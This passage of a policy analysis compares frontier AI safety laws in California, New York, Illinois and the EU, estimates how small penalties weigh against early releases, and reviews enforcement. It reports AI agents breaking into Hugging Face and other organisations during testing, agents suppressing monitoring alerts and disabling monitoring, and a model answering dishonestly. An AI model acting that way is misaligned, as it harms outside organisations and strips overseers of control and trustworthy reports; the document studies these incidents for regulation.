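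The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks. Developers fund the office through a compulsory charge, so they can't withdraw the money after an unwelcome decision, as they could with an evaluator they had hired.

New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. An amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a developer now faces at most $1 million for its first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A statute can therefore be revised too, although legislators have to vote on the change.

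Illinois was the third state to adopt a frontier AI safety law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't need an annual independent audit until January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, as Latham & Watkins (2026) note.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final law, also requires developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2028. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to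 publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy.

Such an audit could catch a developer that ignored its framework. But the auditor is required to check only whether the developer followed its rules, not whether the rules were any good. Zhu adds that an auditor who works only from the current text will accept every earlier unannounced change as the new baseline. Auditors could avoid this by comparing the framework with the previous year's version.

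### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework and reassess it at least once a year. According to *Silent Revision*, they must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

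The AI Office therefore learns of changes sooner than the Californian public and can ask questions about them. A developer could write a changelog entry as vague as Google DeepMind's announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but the AI Office receives the full text of each version and could compare them itself.

A signatory may lower its own standards, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks promise. The maximum fine for breaching this duty is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost more than the fine.

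| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Fines possible from August 2026 |
| May the developer lower its own standard? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its duties under the AI Act remain |
| Who must be told? | The public, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, with reasons, within 30 days | The AI Office, with a changelog, within five business days |
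| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Penalties and the value of an early release

Developers don't publish what it is worth to release a leading model a few weeks earlier, so the following estimate uses invented figures. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $26 billion, or $500 million a week. A leading model raises its sales by 10 percent, and the developer keeps 40 percent of the extra sales after paying for computing and other costs. Each week of earlier release is then worth

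$500 million × 0.10 × 0.40 = $20 million,

and skipping a promised safeguard that would take four weeks to build earns the developer $80 million.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Early sales needed to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | About 8 hours |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About 25 hours |
| AI Act, at 3% of turnover | $780 million | 39 weeks |

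If the new model raised sales by only 1 percent, four weeks would still be worth $8 million, eight times California's maximum for one violation. The attorney general could allege several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. Canceling out the $80 million gain would take 80 violations at the full amount in California, or 28 under New York's scale, where the penalty triples after the first.

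Fixed penalties matter more to smaller companies. Under the same assumptions, an early release is worth about $385,000 a week to a developer with revenue of $500 million, so the developer would need nearly three weeks of early sales to cover a $1 million penalty.

The European fine looks far more effective, but that depends on how likely the Commission is to impose a fine and how large it is. The maximum fine of $780 million would deter a developer that stood to gain $80 million if the developer thought it had more than about a 10 percent chance of paying. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer would still gain $2 million even if it were certain to pay.

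These figures leave out much of what a developer risks, since lawsuits can also expose embarrassing documents and frighten customers. An early release may also be worth more than the estimate if customers who choose the first model stay with it. But the state penalties are so small that they would have little direct effect on a large developer's decision under almost any plausible assumptions.

A developer can also avoid the state penalties by rewriting its framework before it releases the model. In the worked example, where delay costs $100 million, even a $150 million fine for breach would not make the developer wait if it could delete the promise first. A larger fine would then only encourage it to revise its promises sooner.

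### Enforcement so far

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

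California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed its value to society.

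Neither claim obviously depends on OpenAI's own framework. IBTimes UK, the Associated Press and AFP mention neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework in their accounts of the 31-page complaint. Bonta could still use both, since a breach of SB 53 might count as an unlawful business practice and a promise in the framework as a misleading statement. He attacks OpenAI's safety promises in general as deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

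SB 53's incident-reporting rules don't clearly cover the attack, which may partly explain why Bonta turned to older and broader laws. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless it occurs in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether this exception applies.

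Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. The suit would force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A court-ordered safeguard would be much harder to change than one in a framework, because OpenAI could not revise the order alone.

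The suit also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, and Bonta refers to 80 known incidents. If each incident were one violation by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. A defendant that misled a million customers would then owe $2.5 billion.

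OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, which supports his point about the industry. But this would be a weak defence if OpenAI had misled people about its own safeguards. No court has ruled on either claim.

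Much of the case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK, which notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to look less hard for such incidents or to describe them less fully. A court could reduce this danger by lowering the penalty when a developer has disclosed incidents honestly and raising it when a developer has concealed them.

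### Public promises as contracts and as advertising

People who relied on a safety framework may struggle to enforce it as a contract, because a contract normally requires an exchange and most readers of a framework have given the developer nothing in return. Developers also warn in most frameworks that they may revise them. A customer would have a stronger claim if its own contract with the developer included the framework, particularly if the contract specified a version that later revisions could not change.

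California already has a more direct promise from OpenAI, a binding agreement they signed in 2025 when Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring. It included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement, citing a Politico report. OpenAI would presumably need the state's consent to change it. The press accounts of the November lawsuit do not mention the agreement as a ground for the claims.

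Authorities don't need a contract to sue over a deceptive statement. Florida's Attorney General, for example, has announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

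However, a developer can break a promise it made sincerely, as in the worked example. If it announces the change before releasing the model, it may have deceived nobody. Laws against deception are therefore most useful when a company never meant to keep its promise, or keeps advertising a safeguard after dropping it. A signatory to the voluntary White House Accord could face similar claims if it falsely said it was complying.

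### Penalties and vague promises

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. The attorney general has a simple case against a developer that breaks a promise like "we will not release a model that lies in more than half of our tests", while a developer that promises "appropriate measures" can argue about what was appropriate. xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying within six months of SB 53 taking effect, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the law influenced that decision.

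Suppose a precise promise carries a 5 percent chance that the developer will break it by accident or that a court will read it more strictly than the developer intended. A penalty of $1 million adds $50,000 to the expected cost of making the promise, which a large developer would hardly notice. A penalty of $780 million adds $39 million, which would give the developer's lawyers a strong reason to remove the numbers from the promise. A penalty large enough to deter deliberate breaches can therefore also discourage precise promises.

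But penalties can also make a precise promise more valuable, because they give customers more reason to trust it. A developer might therefore welcome a law that punishes it for dropping its safeguards, as long as developers can't avoid the penalty by deleting the promise first. Without enforcement, a precise promise may not protect anyone. For example, xAI released a coding model that gave dishonest answers far more often than the company's framework allowed.

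The record since SB 53 took effect does not show whether the law makes developers less likely to weaken their commitments. *Silent Revision* traces six revisions from before 2026 and six from 2026. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 78 percent weakened them in the earlier group and 72 percent in the later one. Too much else changed over the same period to attribute the difference to the law.

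Legislators could limit vagueness in developers' frameworks by requiring minimum standards, as a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would do. Another bill before the New York State Legislature provides for outside verifiers, hired by the developers, to check that developers follow their own frameworks. The second bill would work much better alongside the first, because verifiers would do little good if a developer had promised almost nothing.

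Legislators who set minimum standards would face the same difficulty as anyone who makes commitments in advance, because they would be writing rules for models that don't exist yet. They could put the general duty in the statute and let New York's new office set the tests and thresholds. The office could update these as models and testing methods improved, and unlike a developer, it would not lose sales by keeping them strict.
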